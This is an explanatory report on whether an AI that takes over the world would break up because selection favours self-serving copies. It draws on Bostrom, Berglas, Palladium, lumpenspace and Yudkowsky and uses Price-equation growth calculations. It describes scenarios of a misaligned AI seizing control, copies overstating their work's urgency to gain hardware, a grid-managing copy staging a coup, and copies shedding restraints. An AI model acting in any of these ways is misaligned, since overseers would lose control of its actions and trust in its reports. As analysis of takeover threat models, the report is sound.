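# Would an AI singleton break up from within? Selection for defectors among its own copies

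## Singletons, copies and natural selection

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the word into discussions of humanity's long-term future from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. Some scenarios of AI catastrophe end in a singleton: a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with what people want) gains control of the world, and nobody remains who could challenge it. Some people argue that such an AI would break up from within, because it would have to run as a huge number of copies, and natural selection would spread the copies that served themselves until the whole split.

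### What counts as a singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) gives the agency at the top two powers. It can "prevent any threats (internal or external)" to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Because the first power covers internal threats, an agency that had beaten every external enemy but could not put down a revolt among its own parts would not qualify as a singleton.

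Whether something is a singleton depends more on whether outsiders can interfere with it than on its size. A government of the whole Earth would not be one if independent space colonies or aliens were close enough to interfere. One universe could also hold many singletons, if they were too far apart ever to affect one another.

Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine so powerful that no one could threaten it or block its plans. He also allows for a singleton with no ruler, which could arise from a moral code that tells people to favor others who follow it. Once enough people have adopted the code and can tell who is cheating, the holdouts do better by joining, and the code may become universal. Bostrom counts it as a singleton if it prescribes enough to make the whole world act in a coordinated way. This example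 depends heavily on monitoring, since without it a cheat could receive the preferential treatment and give nothing back.

A singleton also doesn't have to be uniform inside. It could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent singleton might stay almost invisible and enforce only a few background conditions. Bostrom imagines it using evolutionary algorithms (programs that generate variants and keep the ones that perform best) to make its interior more diverse, if diversity helped it reach its goals. So quarrels and competition inside a singleton don't prove that it is failing. It starts to fail when the top level can no longer overrule one of the parts, and it has broken up when the parts pursue different ends and no longer obey one authority.

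In Bostrom's account, all these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but each party gains by pressing ahead. Arms races are one example, and evolution is another. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes futures in which competition among minds that can copy themselves favours those that work without pause and gradually displaces those that have anything we would call a good life. A single state could try to shield its citizens from this pressure, but it would lose ground to states that did not, so selection would then act among states. Bostrom argued that only a singleton could decide which kinds of mind get to multiply, because only a singleton has no competitors to overtake it if it shows restraint. He thus saw a singleton as a way to control selection, whereas the argument examined in this report is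 that selection would destroy it.

Bostrom calls singletons potentially good, bad or neutral. He points out that when a single state goes wrong, its neighbours can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or set it an example, but a bad singleton has no neighbours to do this. *Singleton*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk, adds that a singleton need not support a civilisation and might destroy one on coming to power.

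Bostrom also proposed the singleton hypothesis, which holds that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than not, but regards the question as open. His evidence is mainly a historical trend, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now international bodies, which he extrapolates to its end point. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI would make a singleton easier to create, while widespread cryptography might hinder the kinds that depend on strong central control. Once formed, he wrote, a singleton "might be perpetually stable", provided that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies became good enough to stop internal challenges from emerging.

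### Gaining control and keeping it

In the fast version of an AI takeover, an AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve its own design. Each improved version is a better researcher, so the next improvement comes sooner. Writers call this an intelligence explosion. If it happens in one place before anyone else catches up, a single AI ends up far ahead of every other AI, company and government. In 2005, Bostrom described a "decisive lead" that an agency might gain through a breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of single molecules) and then use to stop others from catching up, above all in technologies essential to its security. The usual term now is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to defeat all rivals and take control of the world.

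AI already speeds up AI research to some degree. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that much of the increase came from AI's help, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The leap in the scenario is much faster than a doubling over a year, and it assumes that the feedback grows far stronger.

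An AI takeover occurs when an AI gains control of the world against the will of humans. How long it keeps control is a separate question. A decisive strategic advantage is an advantage over outsiders, consisting of better technology, better plans and faster research. Copies of the AI have all of these too, so something other than superior ability must keep them in line. Bostrom similarly wrote that a stable singleton must lack external competitors and must also regulate its domestic affairs so that no internal challenge to its constitution can arise.

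A singleton can by definition prevent internal threats, but this is more naturally read to mean that an AI is a singleton for as long as it can fend off rivals, an ability it may lose later as its parts change. If the definition required permanence, an AI that broke up from within would never have been a singleton, and the whole argument could be dismissed as contradictory. But Bostrom treats perpetual stability as something a singleton might achieve with the right technology, which would make little sense if permanence were already part of the meaning. A durable singleton is then one that keeps both its unity and its goals over some stated period. The period has to be stated because a regime that splits after a century has lasted a long time for anyone alive at the takeover, but is brief on the scale of the cosmic futures Bostrom writes about.

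A durable singleton has to avoid both splitting up and drifting from its original goals, and either can happen without the other. Its goals might change in the same way in every copy, so that after a thousand years a perfectly united agency still rules the world but pursues something its first version would have opposed. Or it might split into factions that all still care about the original goal but disagree about how to reach it.

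### Why one AI would be many

Training one of today's AI models produces a large file of numbers, called the model's weights, which any suitable computer can load and run. A company can run thousands of copies of the same model at once. Each copy has its own task and working memory, and it has no access to what the others are doing unless somebody connects them.

The number of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as writing and running code) working at once is already large. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that about 30,000 had been at work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform for research and engineering, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An AI that had to run a world's factories, laboratories, power stations and armies would presumably need far more. Once its domain extended into space, it could not replace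 them with a single very large mind in one place, because a signal takes minutes to reach Mars and years to reach the nearest star. Distant parts would have to act on their own judgement.

The members of such a population relate to the original in different ways:

- A copy is a duplicate of the AI. It starts with the same program, and so with the same abilities and goals.
- A subagent is a system that the AI builds or starts to do part of its work. It may be a copy with narrow instructions or a much simpler program.
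- A successor is a changed version that replaces the AI, as a new model replaces an old one.

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes agents that already run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. AI systems do not yet design their own successors without human help. Anthropic writes that agents could eventually become able to build and train models themselves, in which case Claude could continuously improve later versions of Claude.

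The categories overlap in practice. A subagent that starts as an exact copy may spend a year learning a specialised job and end up quite unlike the other copies. If the AI then makes a thousand duplicates of the specialist, they are close to a new lineage. Bostrom noticed this in 2004. He thought checks on each copy could make copying errors negligible, but he was much less sure that anyone could foresee the effects of growth, learning and the recombination of mental parts.

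Copying is also fast. A human child takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity. Bostrom pointed out that an AI or an uploaded human mind could reproduce almost instantly, and that the copy would need no childhood because it would start out identical to the original. He said such a population could double in days or less. At one doubling a day, a single program would have more than a billion copies after 30 days.

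An AI that kept copying itself would eventually run out of computers. Bostrom makes the general point by comparing growth rates. Even a civilisation that expanded in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only as a power of the time elapsed (he gives the square), while an unchecked population grows exponentially and so eventually outgrows its resources. Since not every possible program can run, something has to determine which ones get the hardware, whether that is a central plan, a market or seizure, and natural selection might act at this point.

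### Variation, inheritance, unequal reproduction

Natural selection happens when the members of a population differ from one another (variation), offspring tend to resemble their parents in these differences (inheritance), and some members leave more offspring than others because of the differences (unequal reproduction). The features that lead to more offspring then become more common.

In a lawn that someone mows every week, some dandelions are tall and others are short. The seeds of short plants tend to grow into short plants. The mower cuts off the tall plants' flowers before they set seed but passes over many of the short ones, so after some years most of the dandelions are short. If 10% of the plants are short at the start, and each short plant leaves two descendants for every one that a tall plant leaves, short plants make up 18% of the next generation, 31% of the one after, and 47%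 of the third.

The process stops if any one ingredient is missing. If all the plants are the same height, mowing can't favor shorter ones. If height depends only on the soil where a seed lands, the survivors' seeds grow into the same mix of heights as before. If the gardener sets the blade too high to cut any flowers, tall and short plants seed equally and their shares stay roughly the same. When all the ingredients are present, short dandelions spread even though the gardener would rather have none and dandelions have no preferences.

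The same three ingredients can be present in a population of programs. Copies might come to behave differently. Some of these differences might pass to further copies, for instance because they are in the weights or stored memories that a duplicate receives. Biologists call such differences heritable variation. The system might also duplicate some copies more often than others or keep them running longer, which has the same effect for a program that does not age. Selection has a real effect only if there is enough heritable variation and the differences in reproduction are large enough.

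### What makes a copy a defector

A defector is a copy, subagent or successor that gains resources or further copies for itself at the expense of the whole, whatever its motives.

Suppose an AI governs through a million copies and gives extra hardware to those that report the most urgent work. After a long stretch on an engineering problem, one copy comes to overestimate the urgency of its own work, and sincerely reports it as more urgent than it is. The scheduler gives it more machines and starts more copies of it, which make the same error in their own reports, leaving useful projects elsewhere without enough hardware. The original copy is a defector, even though it has no plan to rebel and may well consider itself completely loyal to the AI.

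A copy that thinks the AI's whole policy is mistaken and objects at every opportunity, but does its job and uses only what it has been allotted, is a dissident rather than a defector, at least so far. A copy that multiplies because the AI really needs more engineers is not a defector either, however numerous it becomes, since the whole gains from the increase. Harder cases require a standard for "at the expense of the whole", and the natural one for a singleton is its original goals. A copy defects if its gains leave the AI less able to achieve those goals. This test would be hard to apply to a successor that has revised the goals with the agreement of every other part.

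Defector selection is the process by which defectors become a larger share of the population because the system copies or keeps them more often than the rest. A single theft is not defector selection. If a copy seizes a data centre and the AI deletes it the next day, leaving no duplicates, the AI has lost a day's work but the make-up of its population has not changed. The inflated reports do count, because each new copy inherits the habit that led to its creation. A deliberate conspiracy could spread in the same way if the conspirators' recruits or duplicates kept becoming a larger share of the population, but defector selection can begin without a conspiracy.

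## The argument that a singleton would undo itself

The argument starts from defector selection and ends in a claim about probability. It has seven steps:

1. An AI that controls the world runs as a large population of copies, subagents and successors.
2. The members of this population differ, and they pass on some of their differences when the system copies them.
3. Some of these differences let a member gain resources or further copies at the expense of the whole.
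4. Policing (the detection and removal of defectors by the rest of the system) cannot contain such members for ever.
5. So the singleton breaks up.
6. Scenarios of AI takeover depend on a durable singleton.
7. So AI takeover is less likely than people suppose.

This numbered version is a reconstruction. Most of the steps come from three online essays, none of which contains all seven. Steps 1 to 5 contradict an assumption that writers on AI often make, that a singleton would be stable. For example, Hoffman's *Paths to singleton* calls a singleton "overwhelmingly likely to be a stable outcome" once it exists.

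### A population whose members differ

Premise 1 requires more than a large number of copies. A million computers running the same calculator program aren't an evolving population, because the programs don't compete for anything or leave descendants. The premise depends on whether copies of an AI are separate members of a population, like rabbits in a field, or parts of one agent that runs in many places.

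In the LessWrong essay *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, Anthony Berglas thought it very unlikely that one uniform intelligence could control the world. It would have to run on many computers, with many somewhat independent processes, and he considered it almost certain that these would eventually fragment to some extent. He also applied natural selection to pieces of an AI much smaller than a copy. If one part writes a better theorem prover (a program that finds mathematical proofs), the other parts soon switch to it and the old prover "dies". Berglas concluded that the AI would in time consist of the components that were best at promoting themselves. But the new prover spreads because it is better at proving theorems, which is what the AI uses it for. Similarly, a farmer who breeds from the fastest horses is selecting them for his own purposes, and this doesn't give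 the horses control of the farm.

Another of his examples shows that exchange can make AIs more alike as well as more different. Three AIs, Alice, Bob and Carol, start out as independent designs and swap improved components until they are practically one AI running on five computer systems. Then Alice develops a new component for game theory and keeps it to herself to dominate the others. Bob and Carol retaliate, eventually take over her hardware and absorb the component. Meanwhile one computer loses contact for a while and develops into a fourth AI, Dave, which may later merge in part with Bob and Carol. Sharing what they learn makes the AIs in this example more alike, and they diverge when the sharing stops. Copies that do different jobs will therefore not necessarily build up lasting differences.

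Premise 2 therefore depends both on whether a computer can copy a program exactly and on whether copies that start out identical keep the same goals as they learn, act and redesign themselves. Even perfect copying would pass on any changes a copy had acquired while running.

Berglas's main case involves a change of this kind. The orthogonality thesis in his title is the claim, associated with Bostrom, that an agent of any intelligence can have almost any goal. The stock example is an AI that wants only to make paperclips and turns everything it can reach into paperclips or the machines that make them. Berglas imagined several superintelligent paperclip makers, one of which loses this goal through a random event or a programming error and is left pursuing only its own existence. Because it no longer uses resources to make paperclips, it gradually becomes much better at existing than the others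 and displaces them. It is then the only AI, until it fragments into competing AIs.

How fast this would happen depends on how much growth the AIs give up to make paperclips. Suppose all the AIs grow by reinvesting what they have. A defector that has lost the paperclip goal grows by 10% a year, while the others put a hundredth of their growth into paperclips and grow by 9.9%. The defector then takes about 2,500 years to become ten times as large as a rival that started at the same size. If the others put half their growth into paperclips and grow by 5% a year, it takes about 50 years.

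The others might also put almost no resources into paperclips while the contest lasts. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the result depends on patience. A paperclip maker that wants its paperclips now will fall behind, but one willing to wait can put everything into growth first and may even beat a less patient power-hungry AI. Another reader expected the original AI to guard against changes in its values and to destroy AIs with competing goals early, since that would lead to more paperclips in the long run.

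Berglas's paperclip makers also differ from a singleton in that they are rivals from the beginning. Berglas accepted that natural selection would no longer apply to a single AGI with no competition (an AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with abilities about as broad as a human's). But he doubted that such a state would be stable, since any part that started to improve itself would come to dominate the rest. This is a short version of premise 3, and it assumes that the part can keep its improvements to itself and use them against the whole. That assumption doesn't hold in the theorem prover example, where the improvement goes to everyone.

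Premise 3 can hold even if AIs have no drive for dominance. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper about natural selection and AI, sets out an argument by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun that humans have such drives because they evolved, and that there is no reason to expect them in AIs, which engineers design. But a copy that sincerely overstates the urgency of its work gets more machines without any wish for power. The premise does require that the system reward something other than usefulness to the whole. If the scheduler could measure usefulness perfectly, a copy could multiply only by being useful. The most direct evidence on whether defectors find other ways to multiply, and spread as a result, comes from cancer, in which cells multiply at the expense of the body, and from experiments with groups of AI agents.

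### Whether policing can hold for ever

The third essay, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, grants that a superintelligent paperclip maker is logically possible but doubts that one would survive realistic training, competition and self-modification. As in Berglas's argument, keeping the goal puts the AI at a disadvantage, but for a different reason. The AI has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of the world changes, and it has to resist redesigns that would make its motives more adaptive. A patient AI could avoid the disadvantage Berglas described by making its paperclips later, but it would face this one all along. The essay doesn't estimate how large this disadvantage is, and if it is tiny, the selection against paperclip makers is tiny too.

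lumpenspace calls lock-in the strongest objection to this view. An AI with a stupid goal might need to win only once, after which it could disable every competitor and stop the contest. The essay's answer is that being "a singleton is not a retirement plan". The winner still has to repair itself, watch for new developments, "police your own descendants" and prepare for threats that it can't fully model. All of this takes intelligence, so the pressure to become more intelligent continues after the last rival has gone.

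This shows that policing takes a lot of work, but premise 4 is the stronger claim that it fails. A singleton that owned everything could devote a great deal of its resources to policing, and no competitor would be there to take advantage of the waste. lumpenspace allows for this, and acknowledges that one of the things that would count against the essay's outlook is a singleton that locks in a simple goal before selection can act.

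The words "for ever" make premise 4 easier to defend if the risk of policing failing stays constant, because any constant risk, however small, eventually leads to failure. At a risk of 1% per century, the singleton would have a 37% chance of lasting 100 centuries and a less than 1% chance of lasting 500. But the risk could fall. If it started at 1% and the AI improved its policing enough to halve the risk every century, the chance of never failing would be about 98%. The observation that no system is perfect is therefore not enough to support the premise, which also needs a reason why the risk would not keep falling, for example that defectors improve as fast as the policing does.

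*AGI and Lock-in*, a report on the website of the research organisation Forethought, argues instead that AGI would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed specifications of values perfectly, and to build institutions that would very probably go on pursuing them for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. A singleton with a constant risk of ending would have to keep that risk to about 1 in 14,000 per century to have an even chance of lasting a million years. No human institution has lasted long enough to show whether that is achievable.

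### From failed policing to a breakup

A singleton that fails to police its copies does not necessarily split. Defectors could live off the system, as embezzlers live off a state, and leave its central authority standing. Or one line of defectors could replace every other copy, and the world would again have a single ruler, with different goals. This happens in Berglas's scenario when the AI that has lost its goal becomes the only one. He expects it to fragment afterwards for the general reason that so large a system would not hold together.

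*God Hates Singletons*, a December 2023 essay in the magazine Palladium, argues that a singleton would not stay united. Even if an AI kept its original values in every data centre, the essay argues, its "us-west" and "us-east" centres could end up in an armed disagreement.

According to the essay, divisions arise wherever an agent has to create subagents, either because it is unsure which plan is best or because different jobs need specialists. A superintelligence might not know whether to rely on something like industrial factories or on self-replicating nanotechnology. If it can compare them only by building both, each plan gets its own land, equipment and subagents, and the two groups of subagents compete for the same resources. Specialists such as armies, intelligence agencies, industries and powerful cities also develop their own politics, and the essay argues that their practical incentives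 are irreconcilable even when they agree on ultimate values.

An outside enemy can force such factions to cooperate, but a singleton has none, so its factions compete for power over one another and occasionally go to war. War destroys any values that don't help a faction survive and win. A superintelligent dictator could try to prevent this, but he would either lose control as the factions learned to evade him or take so much of the conflict into his own mind that he could not stay coherent. The essay also cites theorems of logic as a sign that the difficulty is fundamental.

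The argument depends mostly on its claim about incentives, and the evidence for that claim comes from human organisations. A general who wants a bigger army has a career, a salary and a reputation that depend on the army. A copy of an AI has no such private stake unless something gives it one. If it only wants paperclips, it should hand its budget to another department as soon as it believes that department would make more of them. Palladium's argument works for an AI only if its subagents come to care about their own branches, or are persistently wrong about how much those branches matter. The lack of an outside enemy also makes rebellion harder, which counts against the argument. Rebels against a human state can often get money, weapons or refuge from a foreign power, but rebels inside a singleton could not.

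One reader of lumpenspace's essay pointed to a historical trend much like the one Bostrom extrapolated, and asked whether being a singleton might not be very hard. A defender of the essay replied with a weaker notion, the "Lonelyton", which has one highest authority in effective control of its domain but need not last forever. The defender counted Uruk, Rome, the Aztec Empire, Calvin's Geneva and the British Empire as Lonelytons relative to the smaller worlds they controlled. On this view, the British Empire was intensely inventive at its height and helped to produce the Industrial Revolution, but it later stagnated and gradually broke up, and its parts went on competing. A larger Lonelyton would likewise have to keep growing in intelligence or decay into competing parts.

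These empires are poor models of a world with no outsiders. Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed the Aztec Empire, and Britain lost most of its empire after two exhausting wars against other great powers. The empires' officials also died, and people with interests of their own replaced them, whereas an AI can keep the same program in office. In the comparison, the empire also decays before selection resumes among its pieces, but in the seven steps selection inside the singleton causes the decay.

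### From a breakup to a lower probability

Palladium's essay comes close to premise 6. It says that the urgency of AI alignment, the effort to make AIs pursue what people want, rests on the possibility that a single AI could define the entire future. The essay rejects that possibility but still concludes that AGI, if it works, will cause human extinction, and suggests that what follows may be good. It therefore accepts the breakup in step 5 but does not support the lower probability in step 7.

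In a related argument, Salib (2026, *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*) argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have very good reasons not to, so self-improvement is substantially less likely than people currently assume. He accepts that doom does not require self-improvement, since humans could build a dangerous superintelligence without help from AIs. But most accounts of AI risk treat self-improvement as a substantial contributor, so doubts about it should somewhat lower estimates of the total risk.

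The strength of steps 6 and 7 depends on how much of the takeover risk comes from scenarios in which the AI must keep control for a long time, and on how long it must keep it. These two factors determine whether a short-lived singleton makes takeover any less likely. Whether humans would be better or worse off after a breakup has no bearing on the premises, so someone could accept all seven steps and still dread the breakup.

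Of the three essays, Berglas's contributes most to premises 1 to 3, but it asserts the breakup more than it argues for it. Palladium's supplies premises 1, 3 and 4, the breakup itself and a version of premise 6. It doesn't need inherited differences, because its factions could form among subagents that never copy themselves. lumpenspace's argues generally that selection favours some goals over others, which bears on premises 2 and 3, and it supplies part of the case for premise 4. None of the essays reaches step 7.

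### Changes and splits that need no selection

A singleton could lose its goals or its unity through value drift, honest disagreement, a coup or a secession, even if premise 2 were false and its copies never passed on any differences. People often confuse these processes with defector selection. To see the difference, suppose the singleton duplicated every member once a year and kept them all running for the same length of time, whatever they did. The copy that overstates its urgency would gain no extra descendants, so its habit would stay at the same share of the population. This rule would stop defector selection, but it would not by itself stop the other processes.

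Value drift is a change in the goals of the whole system. Suppose a singleton that makes paperclips updates the image recognition software that all its copies share, and the new version counts staples as paperclips. Every copy then starts making staples. The singleton is still united and no copy has gained on any other, but the original goal is gone. Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, writes that agents which act to bring about particular outcomes have a strong incentive to prevent such drift, but that preventing it seems very difficult, especially in chaotic systems. He makes an exception for changes that the agents approve of under their current goals. Selection can also cause drift, as it does when Berglas's defector replaces all the other AIs, so a change in a system's goals is not enough to identify the process that caused it.

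Honest subagents can disagree even when none of them has changed its goals or wants anything for itself. Suppose one subagent believes ordinary factories would get the most paperclips out of an asteroid, and another believes self-replicating machines would. They can't both have the asteroid. Better evidence could end the dispute, or the top level could decide it. The dispute leads to a breakup only if one side refuses to accept the decision, which it might do because it sincerely believes the other plan would make fewer paperclips.

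A coup can be over in an afternoon. The copy that manages the power grid might discover that it can cut off every data centre except its own, do so, and announce that it is in charge. That copy is a defector, but it gained power because it had the right job and found a weakness, not because it left more descendants than the others. If it then fills the empty data centres with its own duplicates, the copying is a result of its victory, not a cause. The coup may not even break up the singleton, since one ruler could immediately replace another.

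Distance alone can cause secession. If a singleton sends an exact copy of itself to the nearest star beyond the Sun, a little over four light-years away, a question and its answer will take more than eight years. When the colony meets problems that its instructions don't cover, orders from home will arrive too late to be useful, and after a few centuries it may stop asking for them. This can happen even if the colony was never copied more often than anything else. But once the two parts are independent, each can multiply at its own rate, and if they later compete for the same stars, selection can begin to act between them.

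## Whether copies of one AI would form an evolving population

Premise 2 is that the members of an AI's population differ and pass on some of their differences when the system copies them. In a loose sense this is almost certainly true, since copies with different jobs will store different memories. But for the argument to work, the differences must last through many rounds of copying. They must also affect how often members are copied, by enough for a rare kind of defector to become common before something interrupts the process. Evolutionary biologists have an equation for how fast a rare type spreads in this way.

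### How fast a defector spreads

The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, gives the change in a characteristic's average between generations. In its simplest form, the change equals the covariance between the characteristic and relative fitness. A member's relative fitness is its number of offspring divided by the population's average. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and it is large only if both vary a lot. If tall plants leave more seedlings than short ones, height covaries positively with relative fitness, so the average height increases.

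For a population with only two types, the equation turns into a short formula. Suppose some copies of an AI are defectors and the rest are loyal, and the whole population reproduces in rounds. In each round, the defectors' share changes by

s·p·(1 − p) / (1 + s·p)

Here p is the defectors' share at the start of the round, 1 − p is the loyal copies' share, and s is the defectors' copying advantage. For every copy that a loyal member leaves, a defector leaves 1 + s, so an s of 0.01 means 1% more copies. The product p·(1 − p) measures how mixed the population is. It is zero when every member is of the same type and largest when the two types are equally common. The divisor, 1 + s·p, adjusts for overall population growth. In the earlier dandelion example, 10% of the plants were short and left twice as many descendants as tall ones, so s is 1 and the formula gives a rise of about 8 percentage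 points, to 18%.

Over many rounds it is easier to follow the ratio of defectors to loyal copies, which grows by a factor of 1 + s each time. For a single defector in a population of a billion to become half the population, this ratio has to grow about a billionfold. The number of rounds is the logarithm of a billion divided by the logarithm of 1 + s:

| Copying advantage | Rounds from one in a billion to half | Time at one round a day |
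|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 20,700 | 57 years |
| 1% | about 2,080 | 5.7 years |
| 10% | about 217 | 7 months |
| 100% | about 30 | 1 month |

The defectors are very rare for most of this time. At a 1% advantage, they make up only about one copy in 32,000 halfway through, after 1,040 rounds. They reach 1% of the population after about 1,620 rounds, and half of it about 460 rounds later.

These figures assume perfect inheritance, constant turnover and no policing. Perfect inheritance means that every copy of a defector is also a defector. If 2% of a defector's copies turned out loyal instead, a defector with a 1% advantage would leave only about 0.99 defectors for every copy that a loyal member left, and defectors would slowly disappear. Constant turnover means that rounds continue at the same rate even after the system has filled all its hardware. Policing would counteract the defectors'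 advantage by removing some of them each round.

The formula also has no term for the harm that defectors do to the whole population. If they waste so much hardware that defectors and loyal copies alike make 5% fewer copies, the defectors' share still grows exactly as before, because it depends only on their success relative to loyal copies. Likewise, a copy that invents a better way to cool computers and gives it to everyone doesn't increase its own share, however much it helps the AI.

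The full Price equation has a correction term for changes in the average that selection doesn't cause. If better soil makes every plant taller, average height rises even if tall plants leave no more seedlings than short ones. This term would also include the effect of the software update that made every copy of the paperclip maker count staples as paperclips.

### Why competition and copying are not enough

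In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) used the Price equation to argue against the idea that evolution is inescapable. He was answering Perry Metzger, who had predicted that natural selection would continue indefinitely because limited resources and competing actors that pass on characteristics always create selection pressure. Yudkowsky asked how strong that pressure would be.

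Corporations, for example, compete for limited resources, sometimes produce offshoots and sometimes die. But much of a company's character comes from its leaders, and a chief executive can't split in two when the company does. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can't accumulate over more than about four generations, because the effects of earlier selection have faded. Bankruptcy does remove incompetent companies, so the surviving ones are more competent on average. Yudkowsky compares this to stars. Those that explode soon after forming are less likely to be visible in the night sky, but long-burning stars don't pass their longevity on to other stars, so nobody should expect stars to evolve intricate parts that keep them burning.

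He ends with a list of conditions which, taken together, produce enough selection to build complex adaptations:

1. There are entities that replicate.
2. Their characteristics vary substantially.
3. Their rates of reproduction vary substantially.
4. The characteristics and the rates of reproduction stay correlated.
5. Offspring inherit the characteristics with high fidelity over many generations.
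6. New members frequently make up a significant fraction of the breeding population.
7. All of this remains true through many rounds.

AI copies easily meet the first condition. How well they meet the others depends largely on how the system makes new copies. If it duplicates running copies, including everything they have learned, it preserves their differences much more accurately than companies do. If it starts every new copy from one master file, it still copies accurately, but the differences that arose in running copies are lost when those copies stop. A company that starts a million fresh copies of the same model every day has enormous turnover, but the copies' habits don't carry over to the next day's copies unless something saves them.

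Turnover could also be very low. In Yudkowsky's view, a population that has used up its resources stops evolving unless many of its members keep dying and making room for new ones. He imagined tiny self-copying machines that consume the whole Earth and then replace themselves so slowly that less than one generation passes before the Sun dies. A singleton could fill its data centres with copies and leave them running. But it would still have to give them new tasks, and if it did so by deleting some copies and duplicating others, turnover would continue.

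Even when turnover is high, a small difference in reproduction may have almost no effect. Yudkowsky's main example is a molecular nanotechnology device that copies itself every 1,000 seconds. He refers to a proposal from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, to encrypt each device's building instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble all the instructions. Ordinary assembly mistakes would not be inherited either, since each new device receives the original instructions. A mistake would be inherited only if it reproduced itself. For example, a robot arm might fail to attach a carbon atom when it builds the next device's arm, causing the new arm to make the same mistake. In Yudkowsky's example, this mistake happens to save a little work, so the device copies itself every 999.99999 seconds.

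Suppose one device in a billion has the lucky mistake and the devices double without limit. Devices with the mistake gain one extra doubling on the rest about every 3,200 years. They need about 30 extra doublings to make up half the population, which takes some 95,000 years, or about 3 billion ordinary doublings. The devices would run out of room long before that. Starting from one device, 266 doublings, which take about three days at 1,000 seconds each, would produce more devices than there are atoms in the observable universe. In that time, the share with the mistake would grow to about 1.000002 times its original size.

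Most new beneficial mutations die out while only a few individuals carry them, because those individuals happen to leave no offspring. A rare type of AI copy could disappear by chance in the same way. Yudkowsky cites a rule from population genetics that a new beneficial mutation's chance of eventually taking over is roughly twice its advantage, or 6% for an advantage of 3%. By this rule, a lone defector with a 1% advantage would have about a 2% chance. The rule assumes that luck plays a large part in who reproduces, as it does in nature. A scheduler that reliably rewarded defectors would give them better odds.

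The calculations depend on the size of the advantage, which may not be tiny. A copy that overstates the urgency of its work could easily get 10% more duplicates than an honest one, or twice as many. Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows that copying and competition aren't enough to infer evolution, but a population could still evolve if its inherited differences have large effects.

### One step can be enough

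In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Bostrom accepted that the conditions might be necessary for evolving complex structures, but pointed out that selection can have important results without producing any. Suppose someone unwisely builds nanobots that keep copying themselves until a separate circuit stops them. If a mutation gives one of them offspring without a working circuit, this single inherited loss could start unintended exponential growth.

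The mutant has a much larger advantage here than the device with the lucky mistake, because the other nanobots have stopped replicating. If the mutants double in each round while the number of others stays the same, s in the formula is 1. The mutants then grow from one in a billion to half the population in 30 rounds, which takes a little over eight hours at 1,000 seconds a round. No further mutations are needed, and the mutant doesn't have to be better than the original design at anything.

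The same could be true of an AI's copies, which start with all the abilities they need to run laboratories and write software. A copy might become dangerous to the whole just by losing a restraint, such as the habit of handing back machines when a job is finished. Losing a restraint is also easier than gaining a complex ability, because there are usually many ways to break a mechanism and few ways to improve it.

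The system could make such losses rarer by using several restraints. If each of two independent restraints fails in one copy in a million, both fail in about one copy in a trillion. But independence is hard to ensure in a mind, unlike in a nanobot with two stop circuits, because a copy that came to believe its own project mattered more than all the others might find reasons to ignore every restraint at once.

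Bostrom took his other example from the economist Robin Hanson, whose *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) considers a wave of colonists spreading from star to star, with each colony sending out "seeds" to found new ones. If nobody can enforce property rights in the unsettled systems, the colonists who stay near the leading edge will eventually be those whose strategies give the highest sustainable average speed. Bostrom noted that such colonists could be very rare at the start and still come to dominate the frontier, without evolving any new complexity.

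This process favours the fastest colonists without needing to build up new traits as the evolution of an eye does, much as a long race puts the fastest runners in front. It needs only some initial difference in speed, colonies that keep their founders' strategy, and enough distance. The distance available is long but finite, since the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies out of reach. Hanson's result also depends on the absence of enforceable property rights, which a singleton might be able to provide by deciding in advance who may settle which star. Enforcing that decision would be difficult when the fastest colonists were moving away from the singleton's centre at close to the speed of light.

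### Where inherited differences could come from

Copies could come to differ through storage errors, further training, memories and instructions, or redesign.

**Storage errors.** A faulty memory chip or a stray particle from space can flip a bit in a stored program, and every copy made from the damaged file then has the same change. This is the closest equivalent to a biological mutation. *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, puts the raw error rate in copying DNA at about one in 100,000 letters. Proofreading and repair reduce this to no more than about one in 10 billion in cells like ours. At that rate, a computer copying a file of 10 trillion bits would make about 1,000 errors each time. But a computer can compare a copy with the original and correct it, so storage errors could be extremely rare. Most of the remaining errors would probably have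 no noticeable effect or make the program slightly worse.

Ordinary use of an AI model doesn't change its weights, but the system could train a copy further on that copy's particular job. This would change the copy's weights, and all its later duplicates would inherit the changes. A duplicate of a well-trained engineering copy would be a good engineer from the start, whereas animals aren't born with what their parents learned. How common such differences are depends on how the AI organises its training. If it pools all the copies' experience and trains one new model for the whole population, the copies' weights may hardly differ. If it trains a million copies separately, it gets up to a million new inheritable variants, each likely to differ from the original in more ways than intended.

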